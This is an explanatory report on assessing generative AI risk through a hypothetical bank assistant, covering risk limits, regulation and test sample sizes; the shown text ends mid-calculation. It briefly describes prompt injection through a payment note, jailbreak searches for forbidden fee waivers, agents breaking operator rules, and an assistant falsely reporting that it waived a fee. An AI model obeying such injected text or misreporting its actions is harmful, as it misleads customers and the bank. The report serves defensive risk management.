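# Assessing and Controlling the Risks of Generative AI: Fairness, Privacy, Robustness, Transparency and Security

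## The five risk categories and the six places to intervene

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Companies and public bodies use it to answer customers, draft letters and summarise records, and increasingly let it carry out small tasks without a person approving each step. It fails differently from older software because nobody writes its answers in advance and the same question can produce different answers at different times. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI of any kind caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The database's editors draw mostly on English-language and high-profile reports, so the true number is probably much higher.

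Organisations that deploy generative AI commonly sort its risks into five categories: fairness, privacy, robustness, transparency and security, which here includes deliberate misuse. They reduce these risks with controls, which are measures that lower the chance of a failure or the harm it causes. Controls can act in six places: measurement, data, the training objective, access, runtime filters and documentation. How many of these places an organisation can reach depends on which parts of the system it owns.

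### One request to a bank assistant

A hypothetical bank has an assistant that can read account records, answer customers' questions, draft letters and waive small fees. A customer logs in and asks why the bank charged her $25 in March and whether it can remove the charge.

Her message first goes through ordinary software run by the bank, which prepares the input for the model, the trained network that produces the text. The bank rents the model from its developer, the company that trained it. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system built on the model into use. Its software assembles one long piece of text, starting with the bank's standing instructions, which are to be polite, give no investment advice and waive a fee at most once a year. The software then looks up the customer's transactions and the passage of the fee policy that seems to fit her question, and copies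 both in, a step called retrieval. It adds her message last, after a runtime filter, often a second and smaller model, has checked it for abuse and signs of attack.

The model reads all this as a single run of text and writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from the likely continuations of everything before it. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Researchers call it hallucination when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The model also doesn't strictly separate the bank's instructions from the retrieved text. Developers train models to give instructions more weight, but a sentence in a payment note still reaches the model as text like any other.

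This example also requires an action, so the model writes a request, in a fixed format, to waive the fee. The bank's software checks the request against a limit, changes the account and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its reply, and a second filter checks it for content such as other people's account numbers. The customer sees the reply, and the software stores a record of the exchange.

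This system counts as an agent because it lets the model act through tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes agents in much the same way. In its description, an agent system typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips it with tools", and larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directed US agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". As the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of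 AI, so both terms cover the same technology.

"System" means the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and user interface. A risk assessment has to cover all of these because the risks depend on what the model is connected to. A model in a bank's chatbot might leak account balances or waive fees, for example, but the same model in a recipe app couldn't do either.

### Five headings, and a failure under each

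Fairness fails when a system treats some people or groups worse than others without good reason. Suppose two of the bank's customers have identical histories and ask for the same waiver, one in standard English and one in a regional dialect, and the assistant says yes more often to the standard English. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, states that bias can arise without any prejudice or intent, for instance from unrepresentative data. Dialect could plausibly cause such a gap, as Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when the questions came in a regional dialect. A service with balanced results across groups can still be unfair if a disabled customer cannot use it.

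Privacy is people's control over information about themselves, from the collection of training data to the assistant's answer. If the bank has two customers called J. Martin and retrieval fetches the wrong record, the assistant may tell one Martin the other's balance. This failure comes from the lookup, but others start in the model. A model may retain training text closely enough to reproduce it (memorisation), or infer something the customer never disclosed, such as a pregnancy from a month of purchases.

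A robust system keeps working when conditions change. The bank's assistant is not robust if, after the overdraft fee rises on 1 January, it still retrieves last year's leaflet and confidently quotes the old fee. Hallucinations also belong here, though some lists treat factual accuracy as a separate category. The change in conditions can be very small. Stanford HAI describes a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief, in which models handled a false statement well when another person was said to believe it, but badly when the user did. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 98.2% to 64.4%. This weakness matters for the bank's assistant because customers are often wrong about their accounts.

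Transparency means that people can find out that an AI system is in use, what it does and how it reached a particular result, and that somebody with authority can check. If a customer complains about a refused waiver and the bank's software kept the assistant's reply but not the policy passage the model was given, staff cannot reconstruct the decision, let alone defend it. Deployers depend on disclosure as much as customers do, and developers are disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they publish, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on training data and on effects after release.

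Security means protecting the system from people who want it to do something its owner does not intend. For example, a bank's assistant might read a stranger's payment note, mistake text in it for an instruction, and give the customer a fraudster's telephone number as the bank's own. Mistaking such text for an instruction is called prompt injection.

The five risk categories differ in kind. Fairness and privacy refer to harms to people, while robustness and security refer to conditions the system has to withstand. Transparency is largely a way to find out about the other four, and NIST accordingly draws it, with accountability, as a bar alongside every other characteristic in its framework. One event can therefore fall under two categories. If a fraudster extracts a customer's account balance from a bank's system, a security failure has caused a privacy harm. The bank needs to record the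 event under both categories, to know whom to notify about the privacy harm and which security failure to repair.

### Accidents, misuse and attacks

The wrong balance and the outdated fee can occur without anyone intending harm. Failures under attack are deliberate, and they differ by whether the wrongdoer is the user or someone else. In misuse, it is the user. For example, a customer might talk the assistant into a waiver that the policy forbids, or have it draft a persuasive letter for a fraud. An input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse is called a jailbreak. In an attack on a user, such as the one through the payment note, the user is the victim and someone else wrote the hostile text. Requiring customers to log in and threatening to close their accounts may deter misuse, because the bank knows who wrote each message. These measures don't prevent the payment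 note attack, because the account belongs to an honest customer.

*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026), a NIST bulletin, likewise separates attacks on AI systems from harms due to misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Agents make unintended actions more serious. NIST, NSA and CISA call it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, and neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to do so. Because no attacker is involved, this is a failure in ordinary use, even if the damage resembles a break-in.

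Ordinary failures and attacks need separate measurement because an attacker can search for a rare failure and then repeat it. Suppose the invented bank's assistant handles 200,000 requests a month and wrongly waives a $25 fee in 1 of every 10,000. That makes 20 mistakes and a loss of $500, which the bank may well accept. Now suppose a customer tries 200 different wordings, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting the fee waived every time it is used. The chance that he finds at least one that works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If he posts it online and 1,000 customers use it once each, the bank loses $25,000, fifty times its ordinary monthly loss. The bank could not have predicted this from a sample of normal traffic, because ordinary customers don't write that way.

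Several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under standard use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested performed less safely when testers tried jailbreaks.

### Who can act at each point

Controls can act at six intervention points, but the developer and the deployer do not have the same ability to apply them at each point.

| Intervention point | What a control there changes | What the developer can do | What a deployer who rents the model can do |
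|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What people know about the system's behaviour | Test the model before release, including its inner workings | Test the whole system on its own customers' kinds of request |
| Data | What the model learns from or reads | Choose and clean the training text | Write the instructions; choose which records retrieval can fetch |
| Training objective | The score that training pushes the model to raise | Set it | Usually nothing; sometimes order extra training through the developer |
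| Access | Who can use the system, and which records and tools it can reach | Set terms of use and close accounts | Require log-in, limit records to the right customer, cap waivers |
| Runtime filter | Which inputs and outputs get through during use | Filter requests to the model and its answers | Add filters for its own rules |
| Documentation | What people can learn about the system | Publish intended uses, limits and test results | Tell customers they are dealing with AI; keep logs; explain decisions |

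Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to raise a score, and the training objective is the rule for computing that score. Early in training it rewards correct prediction of the next piece of text, and later it rewards answers that human or automatic graders prefer. A bank that wants a model less inclined to agree with mistaken customers would ideally change the objective. If it rents the model, it can only add an instruction, test whether the instruction helps, or rent a different model. A bank that downloads an open-weight model, whose numbers the developer has published, can retrain it, but then has to supply the filters and account monitoring that a developer would otherwise run.

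Renting a model limits the bank less than the table may suggest. In the case of the two J. Martins, the most reliable fix is at access, where the software fetches only records under the logged-in account's number. The other Martin's balance then never reaches the model, so the model cannot reveal it. An output filter might have caught the mistake some of the time, while retraining the model would have been the most expensive fix and probably the least effective. Renting matters more when the model has memorised a passage of training text, because only the developer can remove the passage from the training data and the bank can only rely on filtering.

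A party that can act on a risk is not necessarily accountable for the result. NIST observes that developers and deployers may see the same characteristics of a system differently, and its November bulletin still lists clarifying the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Longer lists, and what five headings leave out

The five categories are a selection from longer lists, the closest of which is NIST's framework. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. It places robustness under validity and reliability, which it treats as the basis for the other characteristics. It separates explainability from transparency because knowing what happened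 in a system is different from knowing how the system reached a decision. Safety, meaning the absence of danger to life, health, property or the environment, has no single counterpart among the five. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment in December 2026.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, starts from the other end and lists twelve things that generative AI can cause or make worse:

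- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
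- value chain and component integration, meaning parts from suppliers that the deployer cannot properly trace or check

Eight of the twelve risks fit easily under the five headings, and five of those eight fall under security and misuse. The value-chain risk mostly concerns transparency. Environmental impacts, intellectual property and human-AI configuration fit under none of the headings.

Stanford HAI's AI Index sorts 14 dimensions into three layers. The first covers what AI systems should achieve and has nine dimensions, including privacy, fairness and transparency. The second covers how people manage risks technically and operationally, and consists of security, safety and robustness. The third has two dimensions: accountability and liability, and human oversight and contestability, which includes a person's ability to appeal against a decision. Three of the five risk categories in this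 report come from the first layer, two from the second and none from the third. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that companies do not publish results on most of the 14 dimensions the way they do for performance.

Regulators divide the risks differently again. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its examiners a framework that covers customer service among other uses (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include privacy, cybersecurity, vendor risk, operational resilience and internal audit. None has fairness in its title, though compliance presumably covers it. The invented bank would need a table matching its five risk categories to the examiner's sixteen components.

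*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic list of controls, with 831 measures extracted from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. After trying other schemes, including sorting by risk, by actor and by stage of risk management, Saeri and colleagues settled on four groups with 23 subgroups: governance and oversight (seven), technical and security (four), operational process (six), and transparency and accountability (six). All but 16 of the measures fit. Each of the six intervention points closely matches a subgroup: testing and auditing, data governance, model alignment, access management, content safety controls and system documentation. The six have no equivalent of the governance group, which contains 248 measures (30% of the total) and covers board oversight, whistleblower protection and rules for deciding whether to release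 a model at all. Saeri and colleagues also found that only seven of the 13 frameworks stated explicitly which risk each measure was meant to reduce, and that documents differed on what even a common term like "red-teaming" (roughly, testing by people or programs that try to make a system fail) involved and who did it.

The five categories and six intervention points leave out several risks that an organisation has to manage separately. One is copyright, since training data may include protected works and a deployer can do little about that beyond choosing its supplier and contract terms. Another is the energy and water that large models consume. For a bank, the most important omission is probably over-reliance. A customer who accepts the assistant's figure for an early-repayment charge without checking the contract may lose money, even if the system is fair, private and secure and gets such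 figures right 99 times in 100. Better accuracy may not help that customer, because people have less reason to check an assistant that is right more often.

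## Describing the system and setting its risk limits

Before an organisation tests a system, it has to decide what the system is for and how often it may fail. The work has six steps:

1. State the system's purpose, the uses the organisation permits and the uses it forbids.
2. Map the data that flows in and out, and the tools the model can use.
3. List the people a failure could harm, including people who never use the system.
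4. Rate how bad each failure would be.
5. Set a numerical limit for each risk.
6. Name the person who may accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when all controls are in place.

All six come before testing, because people who see a test result first are tempted to set a limit that the result meets.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups this work and what follows it into four functions. "Map" covers the description of the system, its setting and the people it affects. "Measure" covers testing and tracking. "Manage" covers the response to the results, which may be to repair, restrict or withdraw the system, or to accept the risk. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, and runs through the other three. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the organisation has to set the numbers in step 5. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in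 Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) judges that the four functions fit well with ordinary enterprise risk management. It also finds that most governance frameworks sort risks only at a high level, and that many leave it unclear who is accountable for what.

NIST's draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 of 9 December 2026, keeps all four functions in its diagram, so an organisation that has arranged its work around them probably won't have to start again. Version 1.0 is the one to use until NIST issues a final text.

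### The bank assistant in full

The bank and all its figures are invented. It is an American retail bank with some customers in Ireland, and its assistant has one million conversations a month with logged-in customers. (The 200,000 requests in the earlier calculation could be from a pilot.) The assistant may read the customer's own account records, answer questions about them, draft letters and waive one fee of up to $100 per customer each year. It may not give investment advice, decide on credit, change an address or move money between accounts.

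Customers ask for a waiver in about 20,000 conversations a month. Under the bank's policy, 12,000 of those customers qualify and 8,000 do not. The average fee is $30, so waiving it for the customers who qualify costs the bank $360,000 a month, or about $12,000 a day.

A statement of purpose should also cover who may use the system. The OCC, a US bank regulator, suggests in its 2026 framework for examiners that a bank might record "who or what" may invoke it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A customer may soon send her own AI agent to the bank's chat window to ask for a waiver, and the agent could keep asking long after a person would have stopped out of boredom or embarrassment. If the bank hasn't decided whether to admit such agents, its estimate of 20,000 requests a month may prove too low.

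For the data map, the bank asks who wrote the data in each flow, who can read it, and what it can change. The customer writes her message, and because the bank rents its model, the message and the retrieved records go to the developer's servers. Bank staff write the fee policy, which goes out of date. Transaction records contain payment notes that strangers wrote, even though the records look like the bank's own data. The waiver tool changes an account. Letters go outside the bank to merchants or landlords. The logs hold a copy of nearly everything, often for years. Anyone who thinks of the assistant as "a chatbot for account questions" will probably miss the payment notes and the logs.

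The list of people who can be harmed includes not only the customers who use the assistant but also people named in payment notes, people who receive the letters, and customers who cannot use a chat window and find that the telephone line now has fewer staff. Joint accounts should have their own entry. Suppose a woman has left a violent husband and still has a card on their joint account. He has always been able to read the statements, but now he can ask the assistant which neighbourhood she shops in. A test for wrong or leaked data would miss this problem because the login is valid and every fact in the answer is accurate.

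### Grading by consequence

An organisation with many AI systems cannot give all of them the same scrutiny, so it sorts them into tiers. The OCC's framework is the most relevant guide for a bank. It accompanied the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, and it has six pillars:

- Purpose: the actions the system may take.
- Risk: the consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose.
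- Control: the measures that prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- Oversight: who monitors the system and who answers for it.
- Resilience: the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure while its critical business carries on.
- Assurance: the evidence that the controls still work.

The OCC writes that controls "could" become more intensive as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. A system's risk tier "may" depend on those consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. The tentative wording is deliberate, since the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out. Examiners may still use it, so a bank that grades its systems differently should be able to explain why.

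The OCC illustrates the rule by comparing a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. It says the simple agent could present the greater risk. This seems right on all three factors. A bad draft does nothing until an employee uses it, but a wrong payment takes money from somebody, the agent acts without approval, and the money may be gone by the time a person looks.

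But the comparison depends on details that the OCC leaves open. Suppose the simple agent can only move up to $50 between a customer's own accounts, and the customer can reverse the transfer with one tap. Suppose also that the drafting tool writes the notice that tells 400,000 borrowers about a new interest rate, and the employee who approves it only skims it. The drafting tool is then more dangerous than the agent. The rule still holds, because the consequences and oversight have changed, but "drafting assistance" is a poor guide to the tier.

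Technical sophistication still affects the likelihood of harm and how a system can be tested. Engineers can list the conditions under which a rules-based agent pays out and check each one, but they cannot do that with a model that reads free text and gives varying answers. The OCC allows for this elsewhere in the framework. Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors in classification and reports that the scope and frequency of model-risk work may vary with a system's non-determinism. A sensible reading is that the tier depends on the consequences, while the technology determines how hard it is to show that the system is fit for use.

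The rule puts each function of the bank's assistant in a different tier. Reading account records goes in the top tier, because the bank can't undo the disclosure of a balance to a stranger. Waiving fees goes in a lower tier, even though it involves money and the assistant acts alone, because software caps each waiver at $100 and the bank can absorb or reverse a mistake. Writing letters goes in the lowest tier, as long as the customer reads each one before she sends it.

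The bank would have repeated an old mistake if it had given the whole assistant a single grade of "customer service, low risk". In the early 2000s, the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, from ordinary corporate bonds to the top slices of repackaged mortgage securities (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Such coarse categories create blind spots that can compound over time.

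The tiers then guide where people should step in. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene in practice. If one approval takes 30 seconds, approving all 20,000 waiver requests takes 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Approving every conversation takes 8,333 hours a month, or about 52 full-time jobs, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant. The bank therefore has to prevent the leak in its top-tier function through software instead of human approval. It could have staff approve every waiver, but it chooses to monitor them instead because the possible loss is small.

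The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. The risk of a leaked account balance therefore belongs with the bank's existing operational and compliance risks, where people who control budgets will see it.

### Five limits

The bank rates the severity of a single case on three levels. A minor failure does the customer little harm, and the bank can correct it or absorb the loss. A serious failure loses a customer money or denies her a fair decision, but the bank can compensate her if it finds out. A severe failure causes harm that the bank cannot repair. It is better to describe severity in words and give frequency as an actual figure than to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, as many organisations do. Multiplying gives a frequent typing error (1 × 5) the same score as a rare disclosure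 of someone's finances (5 × 1).

| Category | Failure, and who bears it | Severity of one case | Limit | Who may accept what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The assistant refuses waivers to qualifying customers more often if they write in a regional dialect or as second-language speakers | Serious | A gap of 2 percentage points in wrongful refusals | Chief compliance officer |
| Privacy | It shows a customer another person's data | Severe | 1 conversation in 1,000,000 (one a month) | Chief risk officer |
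| Robustness | It states a wrong balance, fee or rule, and the customer may act on it | Serious | 1 conversation in 1,000 (1,000 a month) | Head of customer service |
| Transparency | Staff cannot reconstruct a waiver decision, so the customer cannot contest it properly | Minor by itself | 1 decision in 1,000 (20 a month) | Head of complaints |
| Security | A user or a hidden text obtains waivers that the policy forbids, at the bank's expense | Minor | 20 waivers a month; software halts all waivers when a day's total reaches $20,000 | Head of fraud prevention |

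This risk register is cut down to one row per category, and a real one would have more. The security row, for example, leaves out the risk of a fraudster's telephone number in a payment note, which could cost a customer her savings and would need a far stricter limit than a forbidden waiver.

The bank needs a reason for each limit. For robustness, it might start from its call centre's error rate. If human staff misquote a fee in 1 call in 500, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would hold the assistant to half that error rate. This comparison slightly favours the assistant, because human mistakes are scattered, while an assistant relying on an outdated leaflet can mislead every customer who asks about overdrafts on the same morning. The monthly error rate might still be within the limit. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's monitoring component covers rare events that could cause material harm as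 well as average performance. The bank could also limit how many customers may receive the same wrong answer before somebody notices.

Unlike the other limits, the daily halt in the security row doesn't depend on what the model does, because ordinary software enforces it. Proper waivers come to about $12,000 on a normal day, so if a trick for obtaining waivers spreads online, it can cost the bank about $8,000 that day, and never more than $20,000, before waivers stop. Honest customers then can't get waivers until a person restarts them. No affordable sample of test conversations can show that the system meets the privacy limit of one in a million, so the bank has to base its confidence mainly on how the software restricts access to records.

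A limit such as "wrong answers should be rare" is too vague, because a project team could find that 99.5% of the assistant's answers are correct and call the errors rare. At a million conversations a month, that error rate would misinform 5,000 customers, five times the limit in the register. A percentage is nearly as vague if its denominator isn't stated. Twenty forbidden waivers are 0.002% of conversations, 0.1% of waiver requests and 0.25% of the 8,000 requests that the bank ought to refuse. A manager who wants to launch will prefer the first figure, but the third is the most informative because only those 8,000 customers could have received a forbidden waiver.

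Senior managers must weigh these risks against others, such as bad loans and branch robberies. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline, recommends using risk registers from lower levels as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The bulletin announcing the draft, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists AI among the risks covered and proposes describing these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms.

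The bank would misjudge its risks if it counted only its own financial losses. If each wrong answer costs $25 to correct and refund, the robustness limit permits losses of $25,000 a month, while twenty forbidden waivers cost at most $2,000. This comparison usefully suggests that the bank should worry more about wrong answers than about cheats, but the same measure is misleading for fairness. If 3,000 of the 12,000 qualifying customers write in a dialect or as second-language speakers, a gap of 2 points means 60 extra wrongful refusals a month. At $30 each, the bank keeps $1,800, so the unfairness appears in its accounts as a small profit. The register therefore has to record what customers lose separately from what the bank loses.

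The last column should name people. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function", without making a phone call first. That person should have the authority to switch the function off, and preferably no bonus that depends on the launch. Acceptance should also expire, say after six months or whenever the model changes. There are some things nobody at the bank can accept on a customer's behalf. The bank should stop and repair the assistant when it exceeds the 2-point limit, but staying below the limit doesn't make discrimination lawful.

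### Dividing the duties with the developer

Several of the limits depend on a model that the bank did not build. The Government of Singapore's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) proposes allocating responsibility in advance according to the control each party has, a principle borrowed from cloud computing. It would have developers disclose, as on a food label, the kinds of training data they used, their test results, safety measures and known limits, the intended use, and what happens to users' data. Where allocation in advance fails, it suggests indemnities and insurance, and notes that some developers had already begun to cover customers against copyright claims. A bank can write most of this into its contract, along with a right to notice before the developer changes the model. However, a large developer may not agree to special terms for a mid-sized bank,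 and Joshi and colleagues regard vendor risk management as unresolved.

In the European Union, the AI Act partly determines this division. It defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. These roles don't exactly match the ordinary meanings of "developer" and "deployer". The company that trained the bank's model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The bank built the assistant around that model and offers it under its own name to customers in Ireland, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the system. A bank that bought a finished assistant under a vendor's name would normally be only a deployer.

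Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

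The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its signatories commit to defining risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance and proceeding only if they judge the risks acceptable by those criteria. The bank's register follows the same order but covers very different risks. The chapter deals with dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model, so a developer can comply with all of it and still supply a model that misquotes overdraft fees.

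The heaviest duties in the Act apply to high-risk systems. The provider must run a risk management process, govern the data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess its conformity before release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The bank's assistant, as defined here, is not high-risk because answering account questions and waiving small fees are not on the list. The bank must still make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

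ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to organisations rather than products. It requires a management system with an AI policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular review by senior management. Both developers and deployers can be certified, and Joshi and colleagues consider the standard particularly useful for organisations that work across borders. If the bank's developer is certified, the bank knows that an auditor found a working process for managing risk, but not how often the model is wrong, because the standard sets no limits on error rates.

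The legal categories depend on what a system is for, so changing its purpose late can add legal duties and delay a launch. Suppose that in January 2028 the bank's product team gives the assistant a tool for judging whether a customer can afford a larger overdraft. The team considers this a small update because the model and chat window are unchanged. But the assistant now assesses creditworthiness, which is on the Act's list, and the duties have been in force for a month. The bank needs a conformity assessment and new documentation, and as a deployer it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. Its earlier tests are little help, since they measured whether the assistant quotes fees correctly, not who gets credit. If the lawyers hear of the plan two weeks before launch, the bank has to postpone the tool or leave out its Irish customers. If the team had reopened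 the register for every new tool, it would have found the line that forbids credit decisions before anyone wrote any code.

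## Testing a deployed system with samples, judges and benchmarks

Once the bank has written down the assistant's limits, it has to check whether the assistant stays within them. It can run a public benchmark, write its own tests, pay people to attack the assistant, or read what the assistant told real customers. No single method is enough. Such tests commonly use a few hundred cases, which will miss most of the rare failures in the bank's register.

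### Four methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares it to an exam with an answer sheet. (An LLM, or large language model, is a model that produces text.) Since every model gets the same inputs and is scored by the same rule, the bank can use a public benchmark to compare models before renting one. The benchmark can't show whether the bank's assistant quotes the overdraft fee correctly, because no public benchmark contains the bank's fees.

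For that, the bank's staff have to write their own tests. They might write questions about invented accounts, record the correct answer to each, and include customers who misremember a charge or ask about a fee that changed last week. If the mix of questions resembles real traffic, the results estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. But the tests cover only the problems staff thought of.

Red-teamers look for the other problems by adapting each message to the last reply, so they can find failures that appear only after several turns. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but the success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter failures, because the testers chose their inputs to cause trouble. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, since a more patient attacker might get through. IMDA describes how the British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run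 WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. Advai started with public sets of attacks, then added 386 prompts that people had written for this service, which proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to it.

Real conversations have the right mix of customers and include requests that nobody would have invented. But the bank can review them only after a launch or a limited trial, and a reviewer who sees the transcript without the account record cannot tell whether a balance is wrong.

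### Testing more than the model

Suppose the rented model states a fee correctly 99% of the time when it has the right page of the fee policy. If retrieval fetches the right page 97% of the time, and a wrong page always leads to a wrong answer, the assistant is right only 96% of the time (0.97 × 0.99). A test of the model alone would miss about three quarters of the errors. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works on AI governance, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that evaluation methods generally don't reflect the risks of real deployment well enough.

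Testing only the final answer can miss faults, because an answer can be right by luck. For example, the assistant might take the overdraft fee from last year's leaflet and pass every test until the fee changes. IMDA therefore recommends also testing the components, either in isolation or by removing one and seeing what changes.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes tests on 17 real applications. One of them, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. Softserve, the testing firm, compared the facts that the application had extracted with an expert's version. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation they should have led to. When a recommendation was wrong, these checks helped to show whether the application had misread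 the report or misapplied the guideline.

A tester evaluating an agent also has to check what happened to the account. The bank's assistant could politely tell a customer that it has waived her fee without having done so, and a tester who checked only the reply would count this as a success.

### How many cases

Suppose the bank runs 300 test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* clean cases the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Applied to the bank's register, it gives these sample sizes:

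| Limit | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| Forbidden waivers: 20 in the 8,000 requests that the bank ought to refuse | 1,200 |
| Wrong balance, fee or rule: 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 |
| Waiver decision that staff cannot reconstruct: 1 in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 |
| Another person's data shown: 1 in 1,000,000 conversations | 3,000,000 |

The last row equals three months of the assistant's entire traffic. The first row holds only for ordinary customers, not for attackers.

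Requiring no failures is also a harsh test. An assistant that makes 1 error in 2,000 conversations has half the error rate that the limit for wrong answers allows, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 conversations. To allow one error with the same confidence, the bank needs about 4,740 cases.

The cases must also be independent. Testers often produce large test sets by having a model reword a small number of questions. If the bank makes 300 cases from 30 questions, and the rewording makes no difference to whether the assistant fails, it has effectively tested only 30 cases and can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Running the same question again shows whether the answer varies, but it doesn't add an independent case.

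IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are reasonable for finding common faults, but the true failure rate could still be about 6% after 50 prompts with no failures, or 1.5% after 200. For rare faults, IMDA repeats a figure from the pilot report. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes there that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

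Comparing two groups takes more cases than many people expect. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of qualifying customers who write standard English and 4% of those who write in a dialect. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. With 0.02 and 0.04, the formula gives about 1,140 cases per group. With 300 per group, the bank would detect the difference only about 30% of the time, and a manager might well take the lack of a significant result as proof of fairness. The number also depends on the rates themselves. Telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,840 cases per group, although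 the gap is still 2 points.

### Correcting an automated judge

When an answer is a balance or a fee, testers can mark it with ordinary code that compares it with the record. This takes little computing and gives the same result every time. To check for tone, completeness or garbled explanations, testers increasingly use a second model as a judge. AI judges marked answers in 13 or 14 of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot, as did human reviewers, but the report's text and table disagree on which figure belongs to which group.

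AI judges also make mistakes. IMDA warns that they can favor longer answers and give different verdicts on the same answer. In the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC adds that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the system being tested, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

If the bank knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the result. Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers as wrong. People have checked its work and found that it catches 90% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of right ones (its specificity), so its false-positive rate is 3%. Then:

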